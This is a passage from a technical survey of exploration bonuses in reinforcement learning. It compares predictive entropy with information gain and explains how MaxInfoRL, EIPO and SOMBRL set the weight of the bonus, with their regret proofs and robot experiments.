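| B, before any visit | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 1.63 |
| B, after one visit | 0.0096 | 0.01 | −0.55 | 0.34 |
| B, after ten visits | 0.0010 | 0.01 | −0.84 | 0.05 |

(The entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative when its distribution is narrow.)

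An agent that maximises predictive entropy prefers A, where it can learn nothing. Information gain is higher in B because it is the predictive entropy minus the entropy of the noise, which is 1.42 nats in A and −0.88 nats in B.

The preference for A also grows as the agent learns. Before the agent has visited B, MOPE2's planner with η = 1 would give up as much as 0.67 units of task reward per step to be in A instead of B. After the agent has learned B thoroughly, the planner would give up as much as 2.30 units per step. As with the noisy television, the bonus for A never declines.

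### Where the difference is harmless

Entropy and information gain rank all choices in the same order if the noise is equally large everywhere, because the noise entropy that information gain subtracts is then constant. *Optimal experimental design* and *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* both give this condition for maximum entropy sampling, the practice of choosing the experiment whose result is hardest to predict. For example, with a noise variance of 0.01 in every state, entropy is always 0.88 nats lower than information gain.

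Adding the same constant to every step's reward does not change which plan is best if all plans have the same length, as MOPE2's do. It can matter if an episode ends when the robot falls over, because the robot then receives the constant fewer times. A negative constant makes falling slightly more attractive, and a positive one slightly less.

The simulated robots in the MOPE2 experiments come close to meeting the condition because their true dynamics contain no random noise. But a network that cannot learn exactly what happens when a foot hits the ground can still model its remaining error as random noise, and the entropy bonus will then keep drawing the agent to such impacts.

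The difference between predictive entropy and information gain matters when noise varies from place to place, such as when a drone flies through calm air on one side of a building and gusts on the other. *Bayesian experimental design for the active nitridation of graphite by atomic nitrogen* (2011) compares the two criteria in a simple test with constant and varying noise. They were equivalent when the noise was the same for every experiment. When the noise was largest in the middle of the range, the entropy rule started there and did worse on average.

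Information gain needs only a small change to handle such noise. *Principled Design of Expected Improvement for Continuous Simulation Optimization* (2026) gives the joint gain from several observations as

½ log det(I + R^(−1/2) K R^(−1/2)),

where K is the covariance matrix of the agent's beliefs and R is a diagonal matrix with a separate noise variance for each point. For one observation each of A and B, the total is 1.63 nats, all of it from B. *Robust Active Learning for Few-Shot Example Selection in Text-to-SQL* (2026) uses the same principle to choose which questions people should annotate for a system that translates questions into database queries. Questions that annotators are likely to answer unreliably add little to the score.

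### From entropy to disagreement

Later methods dealt with model error in other ways. *When to Trust Your Model* introduced MBPO, which trains a policy on imagined trajectories but keeps them short to give the policy less opportunity to exploit the model's mistakes. Xiyao Wang returned to the problem in *COPlanner* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023), which replaces entropy with ensemble disagreement and so leaves out the noise. It adds disagreement as a bonus when the agent acts in the real environment, so that the agent collects data where its model is uncertain. When the policy trains in imagination, disagreement becomes a penalty, so that the agent avoids learning from unreliable predictions.

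At each real step, the policy proposes four or five actions. The agent simulates each one forward for the same number of steps, then picks the action with the highest sum of predicted reward and weighted disagreement. Adding COPlanner to MBPO raised final scores by 16.9% on eight control tasks and by 32.8% on four others. Adding it to DreamerV3 raised them by 9.6% on image-based tasks. In tests that separated COPlanner's two parts, the real-world bonus alone accounted for most of the improvement. On Ant, COPlanner reached 5,268 after 150,000 steps, while MOPE2 had levelled off at 3,441 after 700,000, although the two papers may have used different versions of the task.

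The gains may not come from disagreement itself. On one image-based hopping task, Wang and colleagues replaced it with two other novelty bonuses and got similar results. This does not contradict the comparison of A and B, because the simulated task has no noisy states to distract the agent.

The weight of the bonus mattered more, and values between 0.5 and 1 worked best. Larger values made the agent neglect the task, while smaller ones made it explore too little. The researchers chose this weight by hand, as they had for MOPE2, whereas later systems such as MaxInfoRL adjust it automatically.

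## Setting the weight of information gain automatically with MaxInfoRL

The tests of VIME and COPlanner showed that an agent explores too little if the weight η on its bonus is too small, and neglects the task if η is too large. In *MaxInfoRL*, Sukhija, Coros and colleagues (2024) let the agent adjust η itself. The agent compares how much information it expects to gain by following its current policy with how much it would expect to gain by following a slowly updated copy of that policy, and raises η when the current policy's expected gain is lower.

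### Why no single weight works

Suppose an agent can repeat a familiar route that earns 10 points and provides 1 nat of information, or try a new route that it expects to earn 4 points and provide 5 nats. It chooses the new route if 4 + 5η is greater than 10 + η, which requires a weight η above 1.5. If the designers multiplied all the points by ten, η would have to be above 15. The same would be true if the points stayed the same but learning had reduced both information gains to a tenth.

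Researchers usually find a weight by trial and error. The experiments in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Hybrid Intrinsic Reward Model* (2025) began with a search over four starting weights, and the best was 0.25 for the MiniGrid grid worlds but 0.1 for Atari games. According to *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the right balance may also change during training or between states.

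In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) tried several weights for an RND bonus on a few Atari games. A weight that made the bonus about as large as the game score greatly improved results in James Bond but worsened them in Yars' Revenge. They also ran 61 games with the one weight that worked best overall. The probability that an agent with the bonus outscored one without it was 0.49, about the same as chance.

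### Exploring first, fixing the weight, or constraining it

The simplest way to avoid choosing a weight is to explore first and exploit later. Plan2Explore and OPAX do this because they have no task while they explore. An agent that already has a task must decide when to switch. Two of Sukhija and colleagues' baseline agents maximised only a bonus for the first 25% of their steps and only task reward after that. Such an agent ignores the task for a quarter of its training even if the task is easy, so its regret grows in proportion to the length of training. If it instead explores for a fixed number of steps, it may settle permanently on the wrong strategy.

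With a fixed weight, the agent can explore and exploit at the same time, but it may keep exploring where there is nothing useful to find. Chen and colleagues built a small navigation task in which the agent earns 1 point for every step it spends at a spot near the top of the map. In a corridor at the bottom, coloured dots appear in random places in every episode, so they keep producing an RND bonus. The dots distracted an agent with a fixed weight, and it did worse than one with no bonus.

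Their alternative, EIPO (Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization), adds a constraint. The agent maximises the sum of task reward and bonus, but its policy must earn as much task reward as the best possible policy for the task. Since nobody knows how much that is, the agent trains a second policy on task reward alone and uses it as the benchmark. The main policy learns from

(1 + κ) · r_task + r_intrinsic.

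The multiplier κ rises when the main policy earns less task reward than the benchmark and falls when it earns more. The bonus's weight relative to the task reward is 1/(1 + κ), which is 1/2 when κ is 1 and 1/10 when κ is 9.

In the navigation task, κ fell until the agent found the goal and rose afterwards, as intended. On the Atari games, EIPO outscored an agent without a bonus with probability 0.65, and a version whose bonus weight shrank on a fixed schedule with probability 0.59. In most games EIPO moved from exploration to exploitation, but in some, such as Carnival, it gave the bonus more weight towards the end.

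Sukhija and colleagues had less success with EIPO. They built a version for robot control and tested it on tasks that penalised large actions. The weight of the bonus soon fell to zero, and the agent stopped exploring before it had found a good strategy. This is probably because the benchmark is only the best policy the agent has learned so far. If that policy avoids the penalty by doing nothing, any exploratory movement earns less than the benchmark, so κ rises and the bonus loses weight. The failure may depend on the settings. Chen and colleagues used the same starting value of κ for all 61 games, but their gains were less consistent when they replaced RND with ICM. They suggest that the best settings may depend on the bonus.

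### Replacing random actions with informative ones

Under the common ε-greedy rule, an agent takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest estimated value. Sukhija and colleagues start by replacing the random action with an informative one. Their agent has two critics, networks that estimate the total future reward after a given action. One critic is trained on the task reward and the other on the information gain. With probability ε, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate from the information critic.

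In practice, the agent follows one critic's policy for at least 32 steps before it can switch to the other. On a pendulum task, this worked better than letting it switch at every step, probably because a few isolated exploratory actions do not lead anywhere new. This version, ε-MaxInfoRL, did better than a standard agent and often matched the main method. But it requires training two policies as well as two critics, and the researchers still have to choose a schedule for ε.

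### From Boltzmann exploration to an information bonus

The main version of MaxInfoRL builds on Boltzmann exploration, in which better actions are more likely but every action has some chance. If Q(x, a) is the critic's estimate for action a in state x, the policy is

π(a | x) ∝ exp(Q(x, a)/α).

The temperature α controls the randomness. Near zero, the agent almost always takes the best action, and at very high temperatures it chooses uniformly at random. MaxInfoRL adds the information gain I(x, a) inside the exponential:

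π(a | x) ∝ exp(Q(x, a)/α + I(x, a)).

For example, suppose action A has a value of 1 and an information gain of 0.1 nats, while the less familiar action B has a value of 0.5 and a gain of 1.5 nats.

| Temperature α | Chance of B, ordinary Boltzmann | Chance of B with information gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| 1 | 38% | 71% |
| 10 | 49% | 79% |

At a high temperature, the ordinary agent chooses the two actions with nearly equal probability, while the MaxInfoRL agent is more likely to choose the one with the larger information gain. Once the agent has learned as much about B as about A, the two gains are equal and cancel out, and the probabilities return to those in the middle column.

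With continuous actions, the agent cannot represent this distribution exactly, so it trains a policy network to come as close to it as possible. The KL divergence between the two is

E[log π(a | x) − Q(x, a)/α − I(x, a)] + constant,

where the average is over the policy's own actions. Multiplying by −α shows that minimising this divergence is the same as maximising

E[Q(x, a) − α log π(a | x) + α I(x, a)].

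The first term is the value, the second is α times the entropy of the policy, and the third is α times the information gain. Without the third term, this is the objective of Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), the model-free method in the BARL and TIP comparisons.

The entropy and the information gain usually differ in size, so Sukhija and colleagues give them separate weights. They also replace the exact gain with the upper bound from OPAX, applied to a single step. The final objective is

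E[Q(x, a) − α log π(a | x) + η B(x, a)], with B(x, a) = Σⱼ log(1 + σⱼ²(x, a)/s²).

The sum runs over the dimensions of the next state, plus one for the task reward, because the agent is also uncertain about how much reward an action will bring. The formula for B leaves out the factor ½ in the Gaussian formula, which only changes the scale of η. A step that provides 2.31 nats counts as 4.62, so halving η gives the same objective.

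### How the agent tunes the weight

SAC already tunes α automatically, raising it whenever the policy's entropy falls below a fixed target equal to minus the number of action dimensions. Nobody can set a similar target for information gain in advance, because how much information is available depends on the task and on what the agent has already learned.

MaxInfoRL takes its target from a copy of its own policy. The copy π̄ follows the current policy slowly, in most of the experiments by 0.5% of the remaining difference at each update. If the current policy stayed fixed, the copy would take about 140 updates to close half the gap. The constraint is

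E[B(x, a)] under π ≥ E[B(x, a)] under π̄.

At each update, the agent computes the average bonus for each policy's actions in the same stored states. It raises η if the current policy's average is lower than the copy's and reduces η if it is higher.

When the policy suddenly drops informative actions in favour of rewarding ones, the copy lags behind and η rises, so the constraint counteracts the shift. A general fall in uncertainty affects both averages alike, so it need not change η by itself. If the policy stops changing, the copy catches up and η stays at its current value. The MaxInfoRL weight did not fall to zero on the tasks where the EIPO weight did.

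However, the target is relative, so a policy that gathers little information still satisfies the constraint if its recent versions gathered no more. The method therefore keeps the agent from giving up exploration too quickly, but it does not determine how much exploration the task needs.

### Learning without planning

The bonus comes from an ensemble of neural networks that predict the change in state and the task reward. The variance among their predictions serves as σⱼ²(x, a), and Sukhija and colleagues fix the noise level s at 0.001 for all states. The ensemble has no other role. Unlike Plan2Explore, the agent does not imagine trajectories, and unlike OPAX, it does not plan. For the version built on SAC, which they call MaxInfoSAC, training works as follows:

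1. The agent acts with its current policy and stores each transition.
2. It draws a batch of stored transitions and updates two critics, using the lower of their estimates to avoid overrating actions.
3. It updates the policy to maximise the objective above.
4. It adjusts α and η.
5. It trains the ensemble on the batch and updates the slow copies of the critics and the policy.

In step 2, the critics learn to predict the target

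r_task + γ [Q̄(x′, a′) − α log π(a′ | x′) + η B(x′, a′)],

where γ is the discount factor, x′ is the next state, a′ is a new action from the current policy, and Q̄ is the lower estimate from the slow copies of the critics. The value therefore includes future bonuses as well as future task reward, and the agent can learn to take several uninformative steps to reach an informative one.

Unlike a VIME agent, a MaxInfoRL agent can compute the bonus for any action in a stored state, including actions it has never tried there, and it uses the latest ensemble each time. An old transition therefore does not keep the large bonus it had when it was new. But the agent still needs real experience to learn which actions lead to distant states.

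### What the proofs cover

Sukhija and colleagues prove a regret bound for the ε-greedy version in a bandit, a much simpler problem with no states. In each round the agent picks one option, for example a complete set of policy parameters, and observes a noisy measurement of its total reward. A Gaussian process models how the reward depends on the option. With probability ε the agent picks the option with the most uncertain reward, and otherwise the one with the highest predicted reward.

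If ε in round t is t^(2q−1), with q between ¼ and ½, then with high probability the regret after T rounds is at most of the order of

J_max · T^(2q) + 2Γ_T · T^(1−q).

J_max is the most the agent can lose in one round, and Γ_T is the maximum information gain. The first term is the loss from exploring, and the second is the loss from acting on imperfect predictions. With q = ⅓, the exponent of T is ⅔ in both terms. The agent then explores in 10% of rounds around round 1,000 and in 1% around round 1,000,000. For linear and RBF kernels, Γ_T grows slowly enough that the regret is sublinear, so the average loss per round goes to zero. Ignoring the growth of Γ_T, halving the average loss takes eight times as many rounds.

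Unlike this agent, the agents in the main experiments use the Boltzmann version and face problems with states. They measure their uncertainty about the dynamics as well as the reward, using neural networks instead of a GP.

A second theorem covers the Boltzmann version. If rewards, entropies and uncertainties are bounded, alternating critic and policy updates leads to the policy with the highest combined value of task reward, entropy and bonus. The proof treats the bonus and its weight as fixed, although both change throughout training. It also does not establish how much task reward the final policy earns. Sukhija and colleagues leave a regret bound for problems with states to future work.

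### Results on simulated robots

All the main experiments used five random seeds. Sukhija and colleagues added the same bonus and tuning to DrQ and DrQv2, two model-free methods for learning from images.

| Tasks | Rivals | Result for MaxInfoRL |
|---|---|---|
| Control tasks with joint sensors | SAC, explore-first agents, fixed weight, EIPO | best overall, level with some rivals on some tasks |
| The same kind of task with action penalties | the same | best overall |
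| HumanoidBench: stand, walk, run | SAC | better overall, slower start on standing |
| Control tasks from images | DrQ, DrQv2 | higher scores with less data |
| Humanoid from images: stand, walk, run | DrQv2 | much higher scores with less data |

The fixed-weight and EIPO agents also used information gain as their bonus, so those comparisons mainly test ways of balancing it with task reward. The comparisons are not perfectly controlled, because both agents used separate critics for the two rewards.

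HumanoidBench simulates the Unitree H1, a humanoid robot. The slower start on the standing task makes sense, because the robot begins upright and only has to keep its balance. It has little to discover, and trying unfamiliar movements can delay learning.

The action penalties test exploration more directly, because an agent can avoid them by doing nothing, as some agents did in experiments by Curi and colleagues. Sukhija and colleagues subtracted K times the size of the action from the reward in tasks with a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a two-legged walker.

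SAC struggled with the penalties, especially on the cart and the walker, and the fixed-weight and EIPO agents also did poorly. The explore-first agents did better, but the researchers had tuned the length of their exploration phase by hand. MaxInfoSAC did best, without such tuning. On the pendulum, it covered the range of angles and speeds much faster than SAC and effectively solved the swing-up within 10,000 steps.

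On the image-based humanoid walking task, Sukhija and colleagues removed the random noise that DrQv2 normally adds to its actions. Without the noise, DrQv2 struggled to earn high rewards. When they added the information bonus, the noise-free agent outperformed standard DrQv2 with noise, which is good evidence that the bonus can replace random exploration on this task.

Some of the benefit remains when the bonus is not information gain. In another test, the bonus came from disagreement among networks trained to predict the output of a fixed random network, as in RND. This agent did worse than the standard MaxInfoSAC but much better than SAC. As with COPlanner, several measures of novelty work reasonably well if the agent balances them against the task reward.

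Training the ensemble takes extra time. On one graphics card, 100,000 steps took SAC about 17 minutes and MaxInfoSAC 39 minutes in one software library, an overhead of about 130%. In a faster library, SAC took 5.6 minutes and MaxInfoSAC 7.3, an overhead of about 30%.

### Later uses and alternatives

Independent evidence is harder to find. *FastDSAC* (2026) compares seven methods, including SAC, PPO and DreamerV3, on 25 HumanoidBench tasks, but leaves out MaxInfoRL. The most direct follow-up, *Tactile Curiosity Drives Robot Interaction* (Iten, Proshkin and colleagues, 2026), comes from a team that includes all five MaxInfoRL authors. It points out that a robot with a gripper can collect the bonus by moving erratically without touching any object. Its method, TACEX, weights the ensemble's disagreement about touch separately from its disagreement about vision and the robot's internal state.

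In a simulation without task reward, robots whose bonus included touch grasped objects far more often than the other robots, which rarely interacted with anything. With four objects on the table, a robot with a bonus for touch alone concentrated on about one of them. Adding vision to the bonus raised the number to about two.

Iten and colleagues then used the bonus to improve a large pretrained robot policy on eight tasks, with ten seeds each. The bonus helped on some tasks, but it could distract the robot where the pretrained policy already explored enough. They set the weights for touch, vision and internal state by hand. Tuning η balances the whole bonus against the task, but it does not determine which kinds of uncertainty are worth reducing.

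*Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026) describes a more flexible approach, in which a high-level controller learns which of several intrinsic rewards to apply and when. Its performance generally improved with more intrinsic rewards, whereas a rival method's declined.

*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) introduces DEVOTE, a method that avoids tuning the weight. DEVOTE estimates uncertainty about future reward instead of uncertainty about the dynamics. It rescales the predicted task value to a range comparable with the bonus, then uses a weight of 1 in every environment. Multiplying all task rewards by ten, as in the example of the two routes, would then make little difference. DEVOTE earned a higher return than SAC and three other exploration methods on two robot tasks where part of the reward leads the agent into a dead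 end. In one of them, a four-legged robot earns reward for moving towards a goal behind a wall. The comparison did not include MaxInfoRL, so it remains unclear whether a common scale works better than a weight that adapts during training.

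## Adding model uncertainty to task reward in SOMBRL

A MaxInfoRL agent uses its dynamics model only to compute the bonus, so it has to learn from real experience which actions lead to distant, uncertain states. An agent that plans with its model can weigh task reward against uncertainty before it acts. SOMBRL (Scalable and Optimistic Model-Based RL), which Sukhija and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, scores each plan by its predicted task reward plus λ times the model's uncertainty along the way. They prove that, with a large enough λ, this sum is a form of optimism. More than a decade earlier, researchers had already used a Gaussian process (GP) to make unfamiliar actions look more valuable.

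### GP uncertainty in R-MAX

*Gaussian processes for sample efficient reinforcement learning with RMAX-like exploration* (Jung and Stone, 2012) builds on R-MAX, which Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2002. R-MAX classifies each state-action pair as known or unknown. It assigns every unknown pair the highest possible value, V_max = R_max/(1 − γ), where R_max is the largest one-step reward and γ is the discount factor. The agent therefore heads for unknown pairs until it has tried them often enough to count them as known.

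GP-RMAX, the version by Jung and Stone, replaces the two categories with a scale. It converts the GP's variance into an uncertainty c between 0 and 1, and the planner computes the value of each action as

Q(x, a) = (1 − c) · [r(x, a) + γ max Q(x′, a′)] + c · V_max,

where x′ is the predicted next state and the maximum is over the next action a′. With R_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, V_max is 100. An action whose ordinary value is 40 then counts as 55 when its uncertainty is 0.25, and as 43 when its uncertainty is 0.05.

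Jung and Stone tested the method on four simulated problems: driving a car out of a valley, swinging up a pendulum, balancing a bicycle, and swinging up a two-link robot. It came close to the best possible behaviour on all four and needed much less experience than a standard model-free method. However, a version that ignored the uncertainty did almost as well.

Jung and Stone attribute this to how well the GPs generalised. In the valley, the car's acceleration depends on its position but not on its speed. Their GPs fit a separate length-scale to each input, so observations at one speed quickly reduced the model's uncertainty at other speeds too. After 120 transitions, in the middle of the first episode, the estimated values already resembled the true ones, and little remained to explore. The tasks may also have been easy, because the agent knew the reward function from the start and the car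 lost one point per step whatever it did, so standing still did not avoid the penalty.

GP-RMAX works only when the state has few dimensions, because it computes a value at every point of a grid. For the two-link robot, a grid with 25 points along each of four dimensions had 390,625 points, and planning took up to five minutes each time. The same spacing for the 18 dimensions of the half-cheetah would require more than 10²⁵ points.

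### Planning on the mean with a bonus

SOMBRL needs no grid. Before each episode, the agent looks for the policy that maximises

E[ Σₜ ( r(x̂ₜ, aₜ) + λ‖σ(x̂ₜ, aₜ)‖ ) ], with x̂ₜ₊₁ = μ(x̂ₜ, aₜ) + wₜ.

Here μ is the model's mean prediction, and wₜ is the noise. ‖σ‖ is the square root of the sum of the epistemic variances across state dimensions, and λ has the same role as η in the earlier systems. The agent follows this policy for one episode, updates its model with the new data and plans again.

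With λ = 0, the agent acts on its mean prediction alone. As λ grows, the task matters less, until the agent only explores, like the planner of Buisson-Fenet and colleagues. Unlike an H-UCRL agent, a SOMBRL agent chooses only real actions, not hallucinated controls, so any planner or policy-learning algorithm that can maximise a reward can maximise this sum. *Optimism via Intrinsic Rewards* (2025) describes an earlier version of the method, called OMBRL.

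For example, suppose a delivery robot knows a route that earns 10 points, with a total uncertainty of 0.5 along the way. Its model predicts 8 points for a new route, with a total uncertainty of 4. After the robot tries the new route, that route's uncertainty falls to 1 and the prediction stays at 8. The table shows the scores for four values of λ.

| λ | Known route | New route, before trying it | New route, afterwards |
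|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 10.25 | 10 | 8.5 |
| 1 | 10.5 | 12 | 9 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 28 | 13 |

With λ = 1, the robot tries the new route once and then returns to the known one. With λ = 0.5 or less, it never tries the new route, and with λ = 5 it takes the new route again to collect more data. If the first trip had raised the prediction to 11 points, the robot with λ = 1 would have kept using the new route, which would score 12.

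### Why the sum is optimistic

A plan's score is optimistic if it is never lower than the return the plan would actually earn. The SOMBRL score is optimistic if the model's error in predicting the return is at most λ times the uncertainty along the plan.

Suppose this holds for the robot with λ = 1. The new route's true return then lies between 4 and 12 points and the known route's between 9.5 and 10.5, so the new route might be better. After the trip, the new route's range narrows to 7 to 9 points, so it can no longer beat the known route and the robot is right to give it up.

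Sukhija and colleagues prove that such a λ exists under assumptions similar to those of OPAX: Gaussian noise, bounded rewards, and dynamics that are smooth relative to the GP's kernel. They start with a policy running inside the model. At each step, replacing the model's predicted next state with the one the true dynamics would produce from the same state changes the expected return from the remaining steps. The sum of these changes over the episode equals the error in the predicted return.

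Two facts limit the change at each step:

- The distance between the two next states is at most (1 + √k) · β · ‖σ‖, where k is the number of state dimensions and β is the width of the confidence band.
- As in the OPAX proof, noise with standard deviation s blurs both states. The difference in expected return is therefore at most the largest possible return, R_max · T for an episode of T steps, times the distance divided by s.

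Multiplying the two and summing over the steps gives

|J(π, f) − J(π, μ)| ≤ λ · U(π), with λ = C · T · (1 + √k) · β/s.

J(π, f) is the policy's expected return under the true dynamics, J(π, μ) is its expected return under the mean model, and U(π) is the expected sum of the uncertainties. C is the larger of R_max and a constant that bounds the model's uncertainty. β grows in proportion to √Γ, where Γ is the maximum information gain, so λ does too.

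The best policy's score is therefore at least its true return. The planner chooses the policy with the highest score, so that policy's score is also at least the best achievable return.

### How fast the regret grows

An optimistic choice can still be wrong, but a costly mistake has to be informative. Sukhija and colleagues show that the return lost in one episode is at most

(λ² + 2λ) × the total uncertainty along the real trajectory.

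The λ² appears because the agent uses an imperfect model to predict its future uncertainty as well as its reward. Over N episodes, the uncertainties add up to at most order √(ΓN), because each visit to an uncertain place makes it less uncertain. With λ² of order Γ, the total regret is of order Γ^(3/2) · √N.

The average loss per episode goes to zero only if Γ grows more slowly than the cube root of N. The table compares this with two earlier bounds for optimistic agents, from Kakade et al. (2020) and Curi et al. (2020).

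| Method | Noise | Regret bound | Γ must grow more slowly than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kakade and colleagues | Gaussian | Γ · √N | N^(1/2) |
| SOMBRL | Gaussian or sub-Gaussian | Γ^(3/2) · √N | N^(1/3) |
| H-UCRL | sub-Gaussian | Γ^(T/2) · √N | N^(1/T) |

All three bounds are sublinear for the linear and RBF kernels. For the Matérn kernel, SOMBRL's bound requires the smoothness ν to exceed the total number of state and action dimensions, twice the threshold in the OPAX theorem. With the common choice ν = 5/2, this allows only one state dimension and one action dimension, too few even for a pendulum.

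SOMBRL improves on H-UCRL for sub-Gaussian noise by planning with a smoothed version of the mean, the closest function to it whose roughness stays below a fixed limit. The exponent of Γ then no longer depends on the episode length T. The improvement is limited, however, because λ still contains a factor that grows exponentially with T, and the regret bound contains its square.

Even for Gaussian noise, this theorem, like the one for OPAX, gives little information about short experiments. For a pendulum with an RBF kernel, the bound on the average loss varies as (log N)⁶/√N. This rises until about 160,000 episodes and then falls, whereas the OPAX bound starts to fall after about 3,000.

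### Other kinds of task

The same argument covers several settings that earlier work had treated separately. If the task never ends but later rewards count for less, the agent still has to end each episode at some point. Sukhija and colleagues show that episodes only need to lengthen slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the episode number. With a discount factor of 0.99, the hundredth episode would last about 460 steps. If the agent can never return to a starting state, it learns from one long trajectory and updates its model and policy only after it has encountered enough uncertainty to make an update worthwhile.

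Without a task reward, an agent that plans with the mean dynamics and maximises only ‖σ‖ reduces the largest total uncertainty any policy can encounter at a rate of Γ^(3/2)/√N. OPAX used optimistic dynamics to obtain its guarantee, but this proof establishes convergence without them. The result is consistent with the OPAX experiments with GPs, where the mean planner reduced uncertainty about as quickly as the optimistic one.

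Iten, Treven and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-efficient and Scalable Exploration in Continuous-Time RL*, extend the method to systems that follow differential equations. Their agent, COMBRL, maximises the integral over time of

(r + λ‖σ‖)/(1 + λ),

so the score stays finite even when λ is very large. In continuous time, the agent also has to decide when to measure the system. Its regret depends on the uncertainty along the whole path, including the stretches between measurements, so a fixed number of measurements per episode is not enough for the guarantee. One schedule that works takes n evenly spaced measurements in episode n, which adds up to 5,050 in the first hundred episodes.

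### The proven weight and the one in use

The λ in the proof is far too large to use. For an episode of 50 steps with rewards of at most 1, two state dimensions, a noise standard deviation of 0.1, β = 2 and model uncertainty of at most 1, the formula gives a λ of about 2,400. The delivery robot would then keep choosing the new route until the new route's uncertainty was within 0.001 of the known route's, even though the model predicts two points less for the new route.

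Sukhija and colleagues therefore treat λ as a setting to tune, as most other researchers do. They used λ = 10 in all their GP experiments and the MaxInfoRL rule in the larger neural-network experiments. On a real car, they lowered λ from 0.5 to zero over the first ten episodes, whereas the λ in the theorem grows as data accumulate. Iten and colleagues mostly use a hand-tuned starting value with a schedule and also report good results with the MaxInfoRL rule.

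With these smaller weights, the score may fall below the true return, so the regret bound no longer applies. The theorem gives a reason to add uncertainty to the reward, but any particular λ has to be tested experimentally.

### Gaussian-process experiments

The experiments closest to the theory use a GP with an RBF kernel on two tasks, swinging up a pendulum and driving a car out of a valley. Sukhija and colleagues compared SOMBRL with H-UCRL, PETS and planning on the mean alone, using five random seeds. SOMBRL did best on both tasks, and H-UCRL came second. The order was the same when the agents learned from one continuous trajectory, with the other methods adapted to that setting.

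H-UCRL is more directly optimistic because it searches for the most favourable dynamics. Sukhija and colleagues suspect that it did worse because its optimisation problem is hard to solve in practice. Its guarantee assumes that the planner finds the best combination of actions and hallucinated controls, but an approximate planner may fail to do so.

The simpler search also saves time. The table gives training times for the GP agents and for two neural-network versions of SOMBRL. The first two rows compare SOMBRL with H-UCRL, and the last two compare it with the same base method without a bonus.

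| Experiment | Comparison method | SOMBRL |
|---|---|---|
| GP, pendulum | 90 minutes | 30 minutes |
| GP, car in a valley | 31.5 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| MBPO, per 100,000 steps | 9.6 minutes | 13.7 minutes |
| Dreamer, per 100,000 steps | 42.2 minutes | 46.3 minutes |

SOMBRL was three times as fast as H-UCRL on the pendulum and a little over twice as fast in the valley. The bonus adds more than 40% to MBPO's training time, because MBPO then has to train five networks instead of one. It adds only about 10% to the training time of Dreamer, which already takes a lot of compute to train.

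Jung and Stone found almost no benefit from exploring in the valley, but their planner computed values for the whole state space, so a distant goal could influence the first action. The SOMBRL planner instead searches over sequences of actions. If it finds no reward within its horizon, only uncertainty distinguishes one plan from another.

### Larger tasks and camera images

Sukhija and colleagues added the disagreement among an ensemble of five networks to the reward in MBPO, which trains its policy partly on short imagined trajectories. They compared this version with two that used only the task reward, one using the mean prediction and the other averaging the expected reward over the ensemble. The version with the bonus did best on every task. It was the only one to succeed on two tasks with sparse rewards, the car in the valley and balancing a pole on a cart.

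SOMBRL also learned to control a simulated humanoid with 67 state dimensions and 21 motors. In another comparison, it learned from fewer real steps than MaxInfoRL, which did much better than plain SAC. The lead over MaxInfoRL is probably due in large part to MBPO, because learning from predicted transitions reduces the real experience needed, with or without an exploration bonus.

With images as input, the benefit was smaller. On most tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and Atari, DreamerV3 did about as well without the bonus as with it. The bonus helped on a task of spinning an object with a finger and in Venture, an Atari game with sparse rewards in which plain DreamerV3 never scored. When the researchers penalised large actions on the finger and cart tasks, plain DreamerV3 failed on both, while the agent with the bonus earned much higher returns.

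Plain Dreamer learned faster on two other tasks, reaching a small target and turning an object to a given angle. Sukhija and colleagues think a smaller λ would have been enough for these tasks. They started λ at 2 for every task and let the MaxInfoRL rule adjust it, with a small added penalty that favoured lower values. The rule evidently did not reduce λ quickly enough on these two tasks, which is unsurprising because it does not determine how much exploration a task needs.

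Another group's paper, *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Through Optimistic Thompson Sampling*, reports much faster learning on the same kinds of task, where rewards are sparse, actions carry a penalty, or parts of the environment are hard to reach. Its agent is optimistic about rewards and transitions jointly.

SOMBRL needs a model that can estimate its own uncertainty, which usually means training an ensemble. *Optimistic World Models* (Mete, Sheikh and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by adding a term to the model's training loss that shifts imagined transitions toward outcomes with higher reward. The agent then explores because the model's predictions are too optimistic, without computing how much it has left to learn.

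### Parking a real car

SOMBRL also learned on hardware, where the task was to park a fast radio-controlled car with a drifting turn. It built on a method that Jonas Rothfuss and colleagues had developed for the same car. That method needs little data because it trains Bayesian neural networks with help from a rough physical model, but it plans only for task reward.

Sukhija and colleagues first varied the reward in simulation. With the original reward, the car earns something even far from the parking spot, and both methods learned equally well. As they shrank the area where the car could earn reward, the original method got worse, and with the sparsest reward it failed completely.

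They then ran the real car with a sparse reward. The agent with the bonus learned the manoeuvre in 20 episodes, training on the task reward alone after λ reached zero at the tenth. The original method succeeded in one of five attempts, and in the other four it learned to leave the car at the starting position.

The test shows that, with little data, a few episodes of directed exploration can get a real machine to park when it otherwise would not move. However, the researchers chose a reward that the original method was known to struggle with, so the result does not establish that the bonus helps with every reward.

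### When the dynamics change

All these results assume that the dynamics stay the same, but motors wear out and vehicles carry different loads. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (Iten, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is a particular problem for an agent that relies on a GP's uncertainty, because the GP's variance does not depend on the observed values. Old data therefore keep the variance low even after the dynamics have changed.

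Suppose a GP has ten observations at one point, with a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01. Its epistemic standard deviation there is about 0.03. A motor then weakens, and the true value shifts by 0.5, or about 16 standard deviations. Ten new observations move the prediction only halfway to the new value, because the GP gives the old ones equal weight. The standard deviation falls to about 0.02, so the agent receives almost no bonus for visiting that point, even though the prediction is still off by about 0.25.

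In the confidence band, the change appears as an extra term:

|fₙ(z) − μ(z)| ≤ β·σ(z) + ξ · Σᵢ ‖fᵢ₊₁ − fᵢ‖.

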